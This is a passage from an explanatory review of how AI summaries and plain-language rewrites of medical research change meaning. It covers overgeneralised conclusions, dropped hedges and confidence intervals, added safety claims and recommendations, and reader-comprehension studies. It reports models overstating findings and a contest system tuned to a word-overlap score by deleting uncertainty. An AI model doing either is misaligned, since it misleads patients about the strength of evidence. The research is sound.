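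Some of the changes are also much more serious than others, though every overgeneralised summary counts the same. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would be misled by that. Other researchers concluded that a weekly injection of dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with the disease. This leaves out the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and adds a claim of safety that was not in the original conclusion.

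Advice was rare in these summaries, but it may be more common when the format calls for it. *Sci2Pol* (2025), which tested models on turning research papers into briefs for policymakers, found that even strong models often add speculative recommendations that go beyond the study. Policy briefs normally end with recommendations, which may lead models to add some even when the paper has none.

### Comparison with human summaries

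For the 100 clinical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise new research. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalised conclusions. The models' summaries did differ significantly from the articles, and their odds of containing a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times those of the expert summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

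The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of the human summaries were generalised, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of the models' summaries were, which is less than twice the human share. The figure also combines models with very different results, and GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote four of the six sets of summaries, pulls it down. Converting the paper's separate estimates gives odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its programming interface, 3 to 6.5 for its three sets written through ChatGPT, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

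The human writers were specialists writing for other doctors, while the models had no instructions about who would read their summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee accept this limit, and point out that university press offices have stronger incentives to exaggerate and that models told to write as a medical expert might generalise less. The odds ratio therefore shows that these models generalised more than a careful group of people did. A comparison with ordinary science writers could come out differently, but the comparison with the abstracts doesn't have this problem.

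### Evidence from later models

All ten models date from early 2025 or before. The closest test on recent models is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, the study of AI agents that merge many sources into one research report. A language model compares each main conclusion with the evidence in the cited documents and scores it from 1 (faithful) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially stronger or broader than the evidence. The ranges below cover four sets of research questions.

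| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (Luna and Sol versions) | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

Claude had the lowest rates in the 2025 study, but in this test both Claude models did worse than both versions of GPT-5.6. The two tests are too different to show that the ranking has reversed, because this one combines scope with certainty and has no human reports for comparison. Some of the overclaiming may have little to do with rewriting, since GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

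*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) offers more indirect evidence. It compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Human raters scored the human summaries higher on faithfulness. The models also used fewer modifiers per noun, and modifiers often define a claim's scope, as in "adults aged 60 to 75". But the team did not check whether the missing modifiers were ones that limited a claim.

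In a small informal test described in the newsletter essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch gave Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper to ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the study's three prompts. The same kinds of generalisation did not reliably appear, however, though Grawitch acknowledges that one article is too few to show that the problem has gone. None of these tests repeats the 2025 coding on a large set of abstracts, so it is unclear whether the newest models still overgeneralise medical findings as often.

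### How readers interpret generics

Coding a sentence as a generic doesn't show how people interpret it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees. They also ran ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 50 times each. Each person saw six findings as generics, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", six in the past tense and six with "might" or "the study suggests", and rated on five-point scales how widely each finding applied (from only the people studied to all people) and how credible it was.

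Across all groups, participants rated findings as applying less widely when they were written in the past tense (by 0.36 points) or hedged (by 0.30) than when they were written as generics. They rated past-tense findings as slightly more credible than generics (by 0.05 points) and hedged ones as slightly less credible (by 0.14). The next table shows how far each group's ratings of generics differed from those of laypeople.

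| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists (136) | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers (65) | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 (50 runs) | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (50 runs) | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist who writes a generic may therefore expect readers to take it more narrowly than they do. Experts from other fields did not differ clearly from laypeople, which suggests that knowing the field matters more than having an advanced degree, but the study included only 39 of these experts. The laypeople were also unusually well educated (179 of the 192 had a bachelor's degree, according to the study's supplementary tables), so the general public might respond differently.

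The models' ratings needn't reflect anything like a belief, but ChatGPT-5's ratings do fit with its choice of wording. When asked how best to report a significant, medium-sized effect, 64% of the people who chose a wording preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% preferred "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the second wording in 26 of 50 runs, and its output in one run included the explanation that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek chose the second wording only twice, even though it rated generics as applying more widely than ChatGPT-5 did. So a high rating for generics doesn't by itself explain why a model writes them.

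### Are generics a fault?

Scientists use generics all the time, as the multidisciplinary abstracts show. Peters and Chin-Yee agree that a generic can be justified and can make a finding easier to understand. They judged only whether the broader claims went beyond the source, not whether those claims were true. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a news item about the study, loses that distinction by stating that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases.

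The follow-up found that experts distinguished generics from past-tense claims more sharply than laypeople did. When a generic such as "statins reduce" became a past-tense claim such as "statins reduced", psychologists' ratings of how widely it applied fell by 0.49 points more than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' fell by 0.24 points more. This counts against the defence that experts already understand the limits of generics, because experts who did would rate the two wordings about the same. The evidence is weaker for hedged claims, where only psychologists' ratings clearly fell further than laypeople's.

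Peters and colleagues found that laypeople thought past-tense findings applied almost as widely as generics, which raises a different problem for the 2025 study. If laypeople hardly distinguish "reduced" from "reduces", changing only the tense may not mislead them much, and keeping the past tense may not stop them from overgeneralizing. Losing an explicit limit such as "for 26 weeks" could matter more, but the survey did not test this, because all three versions of each finding described the same people and treatment.

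Grawitch objects that abstracts are the wrong standard for judging summaries. On this view, abstracts are unusually cautious, while a paper's discussion section interprets the results and generalises freely. Readers expect some interpretation in a summary too, so it need not repeat every limit. Peters and Chin-Yee answer that someone who asks only for a summary of a text has not asked the model to go beyond it.

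Abstracts may be less cautious than Grawitch suggests. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) had a model judge how strongly papers stated their main result. In some fields, mostly outside the social sciences and humanities, the model usually judged the claim stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. The study used one model and a few journals from a single publisher, and it measured the strength of claims, not their scope.

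Grawitch is right that a summary has to leave out some limits, but it can do so without widening the claim. "In a trial of older adults, fewer people on the drug had strokes" omits the exact ages, the counts and the interval, but it still follows from the source. The broader claim, "The drug prevents strokes in older adults", is only a few words shorter. For dulaglutide, "controlled blood sugar better than placebo over six months in young people with type 2 diabetes" would have been short enough for almost any summary, and a parent could see from it that the result doesn't cover later years.

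## What plain-language versions leave out and add

People were shortening medical findings for the public long before language models did. Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes systematic reviews, which gather and assess the studies on a question such as whether a treatment works. Each review comes with a plain-language summary for readers without specialist training. Researchers also use these summaries as examples for AI simplifiers and as a standard for judging their output, so Cochrane's rules for human writers also affect what models write.

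### What Cochrane asks of writers

*Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary* (Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes, 2022) limits summaries to 850 words and intends them for anyone who needs brief, accurate information to make a healthcare decision. A summary opens with two or three key messages, because some people will read nothing else. These messages must cover both benefits and harms and state whom the results apply to. Writers may not add information that isn't in the review, or recommend for or against a treatment. That would probably rule out "Ask your doctor about starting it", the advice in the patient's version of the invented stroke trial.

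In *Chapter III* of the Cochrane handbook, Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues (2026) ask authors to make sure that people who read only a summary are likely to reach the same overall understanding as people who read the full review. This standard is about what readers believe, but authors mostly apply it by rereading their own text. The handbook suggests getting feedback from a patient or another non-expert but doesn't require a test.

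Reviewers rate the certainty of their evidence with a four-level system called GRADE. Lay readers told Cochrane that phrases such as "low-certainty evidence" were hard to understand, so writers have to convey the rating by how they word the finding.

| Certainty of the evidence | If the treatment lowers a risk | If it has little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| High | It "reduces" the risk | It "makes little to no difference" |
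| Moderate | It "probably reduces" the risk | It "probably makes little to no difference" |
| Low | It "may reduce" the risk | It "may make little to no difference" |
| Very low | It is "unclear" if it has an effect | It is "unclear" if it has an effect |

On this scale, a model that deletes "may" turns low certainty into high certainty. But readers don't see the scale, and could easily think "may" in one summary means the same as "probably" in another. Pitcher and colleagues acknowledge that people understand these words differently, as did earlier guidance from Cochrane (2017). They add that there are at least three ways to translate "may" into French.

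The stroke trial is hard to classify because Pitcher and colleagues also allow "unclear" when the best estimate is a large effect but the confidence interval includes no effect. A writer who considers a one-third reduction large could write that it is unclear whether the drug prevents strokes. Another, who considers two strokes in a hundred small, could write that the drug may reduce strokes slightly. Neither could write that the drug makes no difference. *Informative statements to communicate the findings of systematic reviews of interventions*, which describes the work behind these phrases, reports that workshop and survey participants worried about the "no difference" wording when an interval is wide.

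### Replacing difficult terms

Medical abstracts contain an average of about 26 terms that lay readers might not know, based on 400 abstracts from a competition at the Text Retrieval Conference, a US series of tests for language technology. In *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track*, Ondov, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe five ways human writers deal with such terms. The last column of the table lists the risk of each.

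| What the writer does | Example | How the meaning can change |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes a common word | "Myocardial infarction" becomes "heart attack" | Not at all, if the two are true synonyms |
| Explains the term | Keeps "duodenum" and adds what it is | The explanation may be wrong |
| Generalises | "Nucleic acid amplification test" becomes "lab test" | The finding seems to cover other tests |
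| Gives an example | Adds "such as Parkinson's" to "neurodegenerative diseases" | The study may not have included Parkinson's |
| Omits the term | Rewrites the sentence without it | A condition or exception may vanish |

Errors often start when a writer treats a broader word as a synonym. A model title in Cochrane's guidance changes "acute partial-thickness burns" to "severe burns". Here "acute" means recent, and a partial-thickness burn doesn't go through the full depth of the skin. Full-thickness burns are more severe, so a patient with one would reasonably think the review covers it. The error may come from the guidance's own glossary, which lists "Serious or severe" as the first alternative to "acute". Elsewhere, the guidance explains an acute condition as one that develops suddenly and lasts a short time.

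*Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) describes an AI system that simplifies sentences from Cochrane reviews. The system's prompt includes a short list of replacements, one of which changes "adverse events" to "side effects". An adverse event is anything harmful that happens to a participant during a trial, whatever the cause. If someone in the stroke trial slipped on ice and broke a leg, the researchers would record an adverse event, but calling it a side effect would blame the drug. The list also changes "RCTs" (randomised controlled trials) to "studies". Randomisation is the main reason to think that the drug produced the result, rather than some difference between the groups, so readers who see only "studies" will find it hard to tell good evidence from weak.

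### Splitting, deleting and explaining

Splitting a long sentence can change its meaning even when every fact survives, because the words that join two clauses often show how the facts relate. In the long version of an example from Pitcher and colleagues, many smokers who want to stop find it difficult *even though* they may use medicines designed to help. The recommended version ends the sentence at "difficult" and starts a new one, in which people who smoke "may use medicines to help them stop". The long version implies that the medicines are often not enough, while the recommended version could be read as a suggestion to try them.

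Splitting a sentence can also separate a claim from its limits. "The drug may lower the risk of stroke. The people in the trial were aged 60 to 75" contains everything in the original sentence, and a careful reader will connect the two parts. But if someone copies only the first part into a message to a 45-year-old friend, the message will leave out the age range.

Deleting part of a text can change the meaning of what remains. *PlainMedScale* (Brocai, Papagno and Ohta, 2026) compares four published accounts of appendicitis. In a manual for doctors, the blockage that starts the disease typically comes from "lymphoid hyperplasia" (swollen lymph tissue) and only occasionally from hardened stool, a foreign body, a tumour or worms. The same publisher's version for patients lists all the occasional causes but leaves out the typical one. According to the website of Britain's National Health Service,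 the cause is often something stuck in the appendix, such as undigested food or hard stool. People wrote all of these texts, and the health service was not rewriting the manual, so this isn't a test of rewriting. But it does show how dropping the hardest phrase from a list can make occasional causes look typical.

Brocai and colleagues argue that whether such an omission matters depends on what the text is for. Someone with a pain in the side deciding whether to go to hospital loses nothing if the text leaves out any mention of lymph tissue, but a parent wondering whether a swallowed cherry stone made a child ill could come away with the wrong answer.

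A rewrite can also easily drop the comparison groups. In an example from Cochrane's guidance, 10 of every 100 people who use nicotine e-cigarettes to stop smoking might succeed, compared with 6 of 100 who use nicotine replacement or nicotine-free e-cigarettes, and 4 of 100 who have no support or only behavioural support. A rewrite might keep just "10 in 100 people stop smoking with e-cigarettes". That number is right, but it doesn't show how many more people quit with nicotine e-cigarettes than with the alternatives, which is 4 or 6 in 100 depending on the alternative.

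Plain-language versions also add information when they explain terms. Cochrane forbids new information but requires writers to explain technical terms, and a definition of "duodenum" is new information unless the review contains one. Most such additions are harmless and many are necessary, but the writer or model has to get them from outside the source. Cochrane's glossary defines an antibiotic as a medicine that kills "bacteria and fungi", although doctors generally treat fungal infections with other drugs. A faithfulness check could not distinguish this definition from a correct one, because the source supports neither, so detecting the error requires a factuality check against outside evidence.

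### The same result in four forms

In the stroke trial, 4% of people on the drug and 6% of people on placebo had a stroke. The relative risk, or risk ratio, is 0.67, and the absolute risk difference is 2 percentage points. Natural frequencies give the same information as counts of people in a group of a stated size, such as 4 out of 100 on the drug and 6 out of 100 on placebo.

| Form | Possible wording | What it hides |
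|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | "The drug cuts strokes by a third" | How common strokes are. A fall from 6 to 4 in 100,000 is also a third |
| Absolute difference | "The drug lowers the risk by 2 percentage points" | The starting risk. A fall from 50% to 48% is also 2 points |
| Natural frequencies | "Of every 100 people, 6 on placebo and 4 on the drug had a stroke" | That chance could explain the gap |
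| Words | "The drug may reduce strokes slightly" | How many strokes "slightly" means |

The first two forms also hide the uncertainty. None of the four forms gives the length of the trial, and neither does the invented source. The length is important because two strokes in a hundred matter more over one year than over ten.

Combining words and numbers covers most of these gaps, and Pitcher and colleagues recommend it. They also forbid confidence intervals, but in one example they give the range without the term, writing that a fertility treatment probably raises the chance of a live birth from 33% to between 37% and 44%.

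The same method works for the stroke trial. Its interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.38 to 1.16, and about 60 in 1,000 people on placebo had a stroke. Multiplying gives 60 × 0.38 ≈ 23 and 60 × 1.16 ≈ 70. A patient could then read: "Out of 1,000 people like those in the trial, about 60 would have a stroke without the drug. With it, our best guess is 40, but it could be as few as 23 or as many as 70." This treats the 60 as exact, which it isn't, but it contains no jargon and lets the patient see that the drug might do nothing or even cause harm.

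Natural frequencies are especially useful for diagnostic tests. Cochrane's guidance gives the example of a rapid test for a bacterial throat infection in 1,000 children, 300 of whom have it. The test is positive for 289 children, 32 of whom are not infected, and negative for 711, 43 of whom are infected. From these counts, a parent can see that about one positive result in nine is wrong. This is hard to work out from the usual measures of accuracy (the test detects 86% of infections and correctly gives a negative result for 95% of uninfected children).

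But these counts assume that 300 children have an infection. In the studies behind the example, the share of children with an infection ranged from 10% to 67%. If it were 10% and the test were equally accurate, about 86 infected and 41 uninfected children would test positive, so about a third of positive results would be wrong. A rewrite that keeps "one in nine" but omits the starting figure is false for many clinics.

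### A competition that rewards deletion

SimpleText is a competition at CLEF, a European conference for testing language technology. In 2026, entrants simplified sentences or whole abstracts from Cochrane reviews. The main score, SARI, is higher when a system adds, keeps and deletes the same words as human writers did. Writers who follow Cochrane's rules leave out confidence intervals, so a system can gain points by leaving them out too.

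Condrey prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to keep the meaning and the numbers of studies and participants, but to remove details in brackets such as confidence intervals and risk ratios. One of the worked examples given to the model keeps "7 studies, 105,839 participants" but drops a risk ratio of 0.20 with a confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.32. The system scored 47.43, the highest of any that worked sentence by sentence.

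Deleting that interval does limited harm, because it is far from 1 and the treatment clearly worked, though the reader no longer learns how well. In the stroke trial, following the same instruction would leave 20 strokes against 30 and remove the sentence's only sign that chance could explain the difference.

Cochrane's human writers also delete the confidence interval, but they have read the whole review and replace the interval with "probably" or "may", depending on how certain the evidence is. A system that processes one sentence at a time has no certainty rating to draw on, so it deletes the interval and usually can't replace it.

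The system also writes five versions of each sentence and picks one by formula:

score = 0.40 × share of source words kept + 0.25 × length score + 0.20 × reduction in word length + 0.15 × share of typical Cochrane words

The formula doesn't check meaning. In a sentence of 25 different words, dropping "not" lowers the first share by 0.04 and the total by only 0.016. A version could make up that loss by using slightly shorter words elsewhere. The formula would therefore be a poor way to choose what a patient reads, though it is a reasonable way to win a contest scored on word overlap.

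### From early lists of errors to tests of recent systems

In early research on simplification errors, Devaraj and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, sorted the errors into insertions, deletions and substitutions and graded each by severity. They found errors in both model output and the human-written simplifications used for training.

Two later projects looked more closely at medical texts. For *FactPICO* (2024), experts checked whether 345 trial summaries written by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca correctly reported the patients, treatment, comparison, outcomes and findings. They judged added explanations separately. *InfoLossQA* (2024) represents each piece of lost information as a question that the source answers but the simplification doesn't, such as "How long did the treatment last?" It contains 1,000 of these questions, drawn from 104 simplified abstracts.

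Those models are long out of date, but the categories still apply. "The drug's makers" in the stroke example is an insertion, the missing interval is a deletion, and "severe burns" is a substitution. Some newer schemes are narrower. The error-spotting task at SimpleText 2026 covers only surplus content, such as repeated text, unsupported claims and fragments of the model's instructions, so it would not flag a summary for leaving out every harm.

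Newer systems do well when people compare them with human writers. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) had ChatGPT-4o write new summaries from the abstracts of 18 recent reviews. Two laypeople and two members of a Cochrane editorial group assessed these and the 18 human-written summaries without knowing who had written each one. They would have submitted the AI summary for publication in 64% of cases and the human one in 36%.

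The editors also used a ten-item checklist based on Cochrane's guidance. The three largest differences were in the title, the results and the limits of the evidence, and the last two matter to someone making a decision. The AI summaries covered the results adequately in 94% of assessments, compared with 61% for the human ones, and the limits in 64%, compared with 36%. The published human summaries usually did not cover the limits adequately, so they are a weak standard for AI to match.

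The trial provides much less evidence about meaning drift, because none of the ten checklist items covers whether the summary's claims match the review's. A well-organised summary with a false result could score full marks. The researchers also built the prompt from the same guidance as the checklist, and the two editors were co-authors of the study. With several of the researchers' early prompts, ChatGPT invented content, left content out or changed the meaning of certain items, which suggests that an ordinary user with a one-line request might get worse results.

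Human checking also affects the results. In *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026) corrected numerical errors in ChatGPT's drafts before participants saw them, so their trial tested a model and an editor together. Readers of a published AI-assisted summary may want to know whether a person checked it. In a joint statement on AI in evidence reviews, Flemyng (2025) asks authors to declare AI use in plain-language summaries.

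### How often simplified versions contain errors

The largest body of evidence comes from radiology. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies covering 12,922 simplified reports. Patients and other laypeople found the simplified versions much easier to understand, and clinicians rated them on five-point scales, where 5 is best.

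| Measure | Studies | Reports | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 27 | 11,400 | 4.45 |
| Completeness | 14 | 1,113 | 4.53 |
| Suitable for release to patients | 3 | 165 | 3.93 |
| No potential for harm | 6 | 122 | 3.79 |
| Reports with any error | 13 | 7,774 | 7.2% |
| Reports with a clinically significant error | 2 | 4,037 | 0.9% |

Across the 13 studies, 353 of 7,774 reports (4.5%) contained an error. The combined figure is higher because the method gives small studies more weight than their size alone would, and those studies tended to find more errors. The rate for clinically significant errors is based on only 38 reports in two studies. At that rate, a hospital that sends out 50,000 simplified reports a year would send about 450 that could mislead a patient about the diagnosis or its severity.

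The models are also old. Nearly all the studies used OpenAI's GPT models, and clinicians rated GPT-4 well above GPT-3.5 for accuracy (4.77 against 4.09), so current models may make fewer errors. But clinicians may not have counted every change of meaning as an error. Du and colleagues found that patient versions often stated uncertain diagnoses as definite, and even if their method exaggerated the problem, 7.2% looks low by comparison. Alabed and colleagues also note that simplified reports were often longer than the originals because models added definitions, explanations and analogies. These additions give clinicians more to check.

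A study of articles on childhood strabismus (misaligned eyes) produced an even better result. In *Large Language Model Simplification of Open Access Pediatric Strabismus Literature*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3 the full text of 85 articles and asked for middle-school-level versions of at most 800 words. The average reading level fell from university level to about eighth grade. Two specialists compared each version with its source and rated 81 good, 4 moderate and none poor.

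A "good" version had to preserve all key concepts, data and conclusions and add nothing. But the average article shrank from 2,787 words to 724, so the ratings depend heavily on what the specialists considered key. All four moderate ratings went to review articles, which lost 83% of their words on average. Case reports lost only 43%, and all were rated good. Cutting more may well lead a model to omit more key content, though it is hard to be sure from four cases. The instructions also conflicted, since the model had to turn specialist terms into everyday language without using any outside information.

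In PLABA, the competition with the 26 difficult terms per abstract, entrants rewrote abstracts sentence by sentence, and science-writing experts scored the results separately for accuracy and simplicity, each from 0 to 100. In 2023 they also scored four sets of human rewrites. The best system got 97.7 for accuracy, slightly above the human average of 96.2, and 91.5 for simplicity, slightly below the human average of 93.6. Among the human sets, the one rated simplest had the lowest accuracy score (93.0), and the one rated least simple had the highest (99.2).

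The 2024 results had a similar pattern at the extremes. Of 19 entries, the most accurate scored 97.7 for accuracy but only 48.8 for simplicity. The simplest scored 92.3 for simplicity, 93.1 for accuracy and 81.2 for completeness. But when Ondov and colleagues compared scores abstract by abstract, accuracy and simplicity were not strongly related, so a text can be both accurate and simple. Experts gave ratings of 0, 50 or 100, so even an entry that scored 93 could have a flaw in about one sentence in seven.

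*Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning*, Google's test of rewriting for school grades, shows the same tension between simplicity and content. Across 240 rewrites, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the requested grade by about one grade on average and preserved the meaning of 94% of source sentences. The model that preserved the most, 96%, missed by 2.4 grades. It may have preserved more because its texts were too difficult, since a rewrite for sixth-graders at an eighth-grade level can keep more of the original. The paper doesn't report whether the misses were too hard or too easy. It also gives one average for all four grades, so the fourth-grade versions could have lost the meaning of much more than 6% of source sentences.

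## What readers learn from simplified and personalised versions

Researchers often measure perceived understanding, which is how well readers think they have understood a text, or tested comprehension, which is how well they answer questions about it. They rarely measure whether readers' beliefs are calibrated, meaning held about as firmly as the source's evidence warrants. Someone who reads only "New drug cuts strokes by a third", the headline version of the invented stroke trial, would probably find it clear and, if asked, would correctly say how much the drug reduced strokes. They might also feel sure that the drug works, although the trial could not rule out that it does nothing.

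### Fifty readers and a chatbot

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, compared expert-written summaries with AI summaries shaped by each reader's questions. Fifty US adults without medical training each read summaries of six different Cochrane reviews. For the first three, they read the published plain-language summary. For the other three, they asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the review's abstract, and the model then wrote a new summary from the abstract and the conversation.

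Each summary came with four multiple-choice questions. Each question had three options, any number of which could be correct. GPT-4o drafted the questions, and medical annotators picked the ones that best covered the review's motivation and results. Readers averaged 9.03 out of 12 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the AI summaries, a difference of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven readers scored higher with the AI summaries, 13 scored lower and 10 scored the same.

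Readers also rated the AI summaries higher on all nine measures of quality, including how well they explained unfamiliar ideas and how faithful they seemed to the abstract. But these ratings had little relation to how well readers scored on comprehension, with no correlation stronger than 0.08. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak relationship.

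Five people scored more than one point lower with the AI summaries, and Chan and colleagues looked at their conversations to find out why. One reader had asked about programmes in childcare centres, and the chatbot described what such programmes often include. The review had found little or no effect on children's diet or physical activity, but the reader chose answers that contradicted this. Another asked only for definitions of clinical scales and types of antidepressant, then missed questions about how well the treatments worked and what harm they did. In a conversation about the medicines acetylcysteine and carbocysteine, the chatbot stressed that they were recommended for children over two. The safety concerns covered in the test were about children under two, but the reader chose the older group.

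These five people had averaged about 11 out of 12 with the expert summaries, so some of their scores would probably have dropped anyway. The childcare example is still worrying because the chatbot's description may well have been accurate, and readers can easily mistake a description of what a programme involves for evidence that it works.

### Why the gain may not come from personalisation

Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice could have raised the later scores. Chan and colleagues chose this order because what people learned from the chatbot might have helped them with the expert summaries. Scores did not rise steadily within either half of the study, which counts against practice as the main cause but doesn't exclude it. The AI summaries were also shorter (285 words on average, compared with 398) and differed in style. Readers had already discussed the abstract with the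 chatbot, so they may have learned more from the conversation than from the summary.

A bigger problem is that the prompt for the AI summaries included the test questions. It required the model to give enough information for a careful reader to work out every correct answer, and to avoid statements that would support a wrong one. The expert summaries also contained the answers, because GPT-4o had to write questions that a reader could answer from them. But their writers had never seen the questions, and they also had to cover the rest of the review. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the differences in interaction, length and style, but they don't mention this one, which could account for the whole gain.

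To isolate personalisation, they would have to compare personalised and ordinary GPT-5.2 summaries, with the test questions hidden from the model in both cases.

### Adding a profile of the reader

The same paper tests another kind of personalisation, without testing it on readers. Five models summarised abstracts with no information about the reader, then with the reader's survey answers about things such as education, income, health and familiarity with the topic. They also wrote summaries using a "narrative backstory", a short first-person account that GPT-5.2 had written from the survey answers.

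A smaller model split each summary into individual claims and labelled each one as a restatement of the abstract or an addition to it. GPT-5.2 then judged whether the abstract supported each restatement (faithfulness) and whether passages from PubMed, a database of medical papers, supported each addition (factuality). A supported claim scored 1 and a partly supported one scored 0.5.

| Model | Faithfulness: no profile | Survey answers | Backstory | Factuality: no profile | Survey answers | Backstory |
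|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | 0.940 | 0.918 | 0.671 | 0.515 | 0.582 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.642 | 0.509 | 0.488 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.964 | 0.935 | 0.923 | 0.606 | 0.505 | 0.589 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.628 | 0.550 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.919 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.596 | 0.456 | 0.534 |

Both kinds of profile lowered both scores for every model. With a backstory, GPT-5.2's shortfall in faithfulness tripled, from 0.024 to 0.077. But its summaries were better at answering the questions readers had asked the chatbot, and its score for this rose from 0.425 to 0.557 on a scale from 0 to 1.

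The judge had only five passages to check each claim against, so a true explanation could fail because none of them covered it. A factuality score of 0.488 therefore does not mean that half the additions were false. The prompts without a profile also limited the models to the content of the abstract. The profile prompts removed that limit and called for explanations suited to the reader, so the profile itself may account for only part of the fall.

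The faithfulness scores are also weak evidence that hedges survived. Under the sorting instructions, any claim worded more strongly than the abstract counted as an addition. If a model changed "may reduce" to "reduces", the judge would therefore check the claim against PubMed and pass it if other studies had found a reduction, even though readers would get a firmer claim than the one in the abstract.

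GPT-5.2 also checked the summaries for content that reinforced bias, such as stereotypes of a group or unsupported assumptions about its members' abilities. It flagged 6.5% of Qwen3's summaries written with a backstory, but at most 1.5% of any other model's summaries under any method, and none of GPT-4o's or GPT-5.2's. These rates are rough, because its judgments matched the majority of four medical annotators on only 60% of the summaries they reviewed. The annotators also disagreed with each other, and some pairs agreed on as few as 40%.

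Chan and colleagues did not test any of these profile-based summaries on people, so the drawbacks in the table may or may not come with better comprehension.

### When the human version did better

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, found the opposite of *RELAY*. They recruited 150 people without medical training through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. For each of 50 biomedical abstracts, participants read either the published plain-language summary or one of six that GPT-4 wrote under different instructions, such as to prioritise simplicity or faithfulness.

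Ratings of the human and AI summaries were similar, but people answered more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human ones. (The paper shows the size of this difference only in a chart.) There was no clear difference when they had to write down what they remembered. The AI summaries did better on three standard readability formulas, which use features such as word and sentence length, so choosing by those formulas would have favoured the summaries that led to fewer correct multiple-choice answers. Readers gave the lowest simplicity ratings to the summaries produced with an instruction to write simply.

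For each abstract, Llama 3, another language model, wrote three questions about the study's motivation, methods and main results. The paper doesn't state which text Llama 3 worked from. If it used the human summary, the test favoured that version, because the human summary may include details from elsewhere in the summarised paper, while GPT-4 saw only the abstract. If it used the abstract, the result is stronger evidence against GPT-4's version.

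Ratings did slightly predict comprehension in this study. The analysis used 1,346 responses and allowed for differences between people, such as a tendency to rate everything highly. *RELAY* compared 50 people with one another, so generous raters could have hidden a similar pattern. Even so, average ratings did not reflect readers' poorer understanding of the AI summaries.

In both studies, people who said they knew the topic well tended to score lower. Guo and colleagues suggest overconfidence as an explanation, because their self-described experts spent less time on the task. The evidence in *RELAY* is weaker, because the study tested many characteristics at once and the association could be due to chance. Even so, it could be a mistake for a system to give self-described experts a harder text with fewer explanations.

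### Simplified text against the original

Google ran a much larger experiment, reported in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 4,563 people short texts from six areas, including medicine, law and finance. Participants read the original, a version simplified by Gemini 1.5 Flash, or both, and answered two five-option questions on each text. The researchers wrote the questions without seeing the simplified versions.

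People who could look back at the text answered 44.3% of questions correctly with the original and 48.2% with the simplified version. The gain of 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3) was about the same among people who could not look back. The gain was largest for extracts from biomedical papers, at 14.6 points. Guessing would give 20%, so readers learned something from either version, but they still got more than half the questions wrong with the simplified one. The researchers think some participants hurried, since they were taking a paid survey on topics they hadn't chosen.

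Readers of the simplified texts were also more confident in their answers, and this gain appeared in more subject areas than the gain in accuracy. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor substitute for testing comprehension.

A comprehension test can miss a change in meaning, as the question with the largest gain, 38 points, shows. The original describes a combination of two lung diseases, fibrosis and emphysema, as "increasingly recognized". Gemini's version calls it a condition "that's becoming more common". Doctors can recognise a disease more often without more people having it, so the original doesn't support Gemini's wording. The question was about what happens to the lungs of people with the condition, so a reader could get full marks and still believe that the condition is becoming more common.

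Accuracy fell on some other questions after simplification. The researchers could not tell whether this happened by chance or because the rewrites had distorted the content.

### How the three results fit together

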